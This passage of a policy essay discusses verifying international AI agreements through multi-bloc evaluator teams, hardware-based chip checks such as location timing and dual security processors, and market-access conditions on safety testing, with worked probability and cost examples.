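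The United States now plans to set up a monitoring panel outside the UN. France's ambassador said his government would study how to enforce the sanctions, and AP mentions a possible team including France, Germany, Britain and the United States. All four want the sanctions enforced, so that team's findings would be as easy to dismiss as those of the team that now monitors North Korea.

An AI body could avoid this by having evaluators from rival blocs and from neutral countries test the same model separately. Suppose each of three teams has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability and a 10% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The result then depends on how many teams must agree before the body declares a breach:

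| Rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One team decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three is enough | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Requiring two of three teams to agree reduces both kinds of error and stops any single government from deciding the result through its own team. But the figures hold only if the teams err independently. If all three use the same flawed test or depend on the same company for access, adding teams helps much less. The IMF's economists made this kind of shared mistake about sophisticated financial markets before 2008.

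The leading states would probably accept published findings more readily than automatic penalties. They might still object that a report could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. Evaluators could keep dangerous details confidential and publish a general description of their methods, each team's conclusion and any disagreement. Refusing even this would show that a state objected to scrutiny as well as to punishment.

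### Checks that rely less on goodwill

Inspectors would depend less on a government's cooperation if they could check AI chips and their use directly. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed possible verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assuming that inspected states might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, but that most of the technical methods would take years to develop.

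| Method | What it could do | State of development in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Count chips in declared data centres and watch them with cameras | Possible immediately, with access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Reveal secret projects or false declarations | Likely to work, with strong precedent |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Allow models to answer users but make large training runs inefficient | Probably possible with minor changes to existing technology |
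| Location checks built into chips | Show roughly where a chip is without a visit | At least two years away |
| Repeating part of a declared computation | Check that chips did what their owner claims | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, which does not yet exist |
| Secure testing of models | Show that the tested model is the one in use | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |

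A server can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. A cheat could delay the reply, but couldn't make the signal travel faster than light. The check is vulnerable because it relies on a secret key to identify each chip, and anyone who extracted that key could have another machine near the server reply instead.

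Hardware checks also require trust in whoever makes the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest fitting each AI chip with two security processors, one from each rival bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could secretly use a hidden flaw in its own processor. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the two did not collude. Both blocs would still have to trust the tamper-proof casing, which might need several layers made by different blocs.

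Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, a manufacturer that slipped in 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being caught. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which inspectors would almost certainly miss at this rate.

These methods could apply the same check to an American chip and a Kenyan one, without either government choosing which buildings inspectors may enter. Governments would still have to bargain over which chips the agreement covers and whether military projects are exempt, and a powerful state could obtain an exemption that way.

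The best argument for technical checks is that they make it easier for governments to participate. A location check can reveal where a chip is without revealing what it is computing, so a government could accept monitoring without giving foreigners free access to its laboratories. But governments would have to accept more intrusive visits until the hardware was ready. A year after the survey, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues still expected inspectors to need ongoing physical access at first. Their draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That would extend inspections far beyond the leading companies.

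### Testing as a condition of market access

Other countries could also pressure AI companies without waiting for the American or Chinese government to join an agreement. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-deployment safety tests. They also suggest that these countries share testing facilities and agree on common rules before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

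The Montreal Protocol set a precedent by requiring its members, from 1990, to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members. This gave producers a reason to want their governments in the treaty, and every UN member eventually joined. However, its early members included the United States and most other large producers, whereas a coalition of middle powers would be trying to influence the largest AI producers without having them as members.

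The size of the coalition matters because a company can leave a small market. Suppose a developer would earn $3 million in each of ten countries, and testing its model would cost $5 million. If only one country required the tests, the developer would do better to leave. If all ten required them and accepted each other's results, it would pay $5 million to keep $30 million. If each country required its own tests, the total cost would be $50 million, and the developer would do better to leave all ten.

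The US government could retaliate on behalf of its companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A coalition would be harder to intimidate than Canada alone, but each member would be tempted to exempt American models in return for lower tariffs or earlier access to those models. Members could make such deals less likely by agreeing in advance to respond together to retaliation against any one of them.

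They would also need to test their own developers' models by the same standards. Otherwise the United States could complain of unequal treatment, as Antigua did over online gambling.

Making market access depend on passing the tests would not require the strongest states to join, because a company that wants to sell abroad would face the tests whatever its government had signed. But this would put pressure only on companies that need those customers, so it would have little effect on a military laboratory or on a developer that kept its best model for its own research. The coalition could also require audits of how companies that sell abroad train and use models internally, so that they could not sell a tested model while running a more dangerous one in private.
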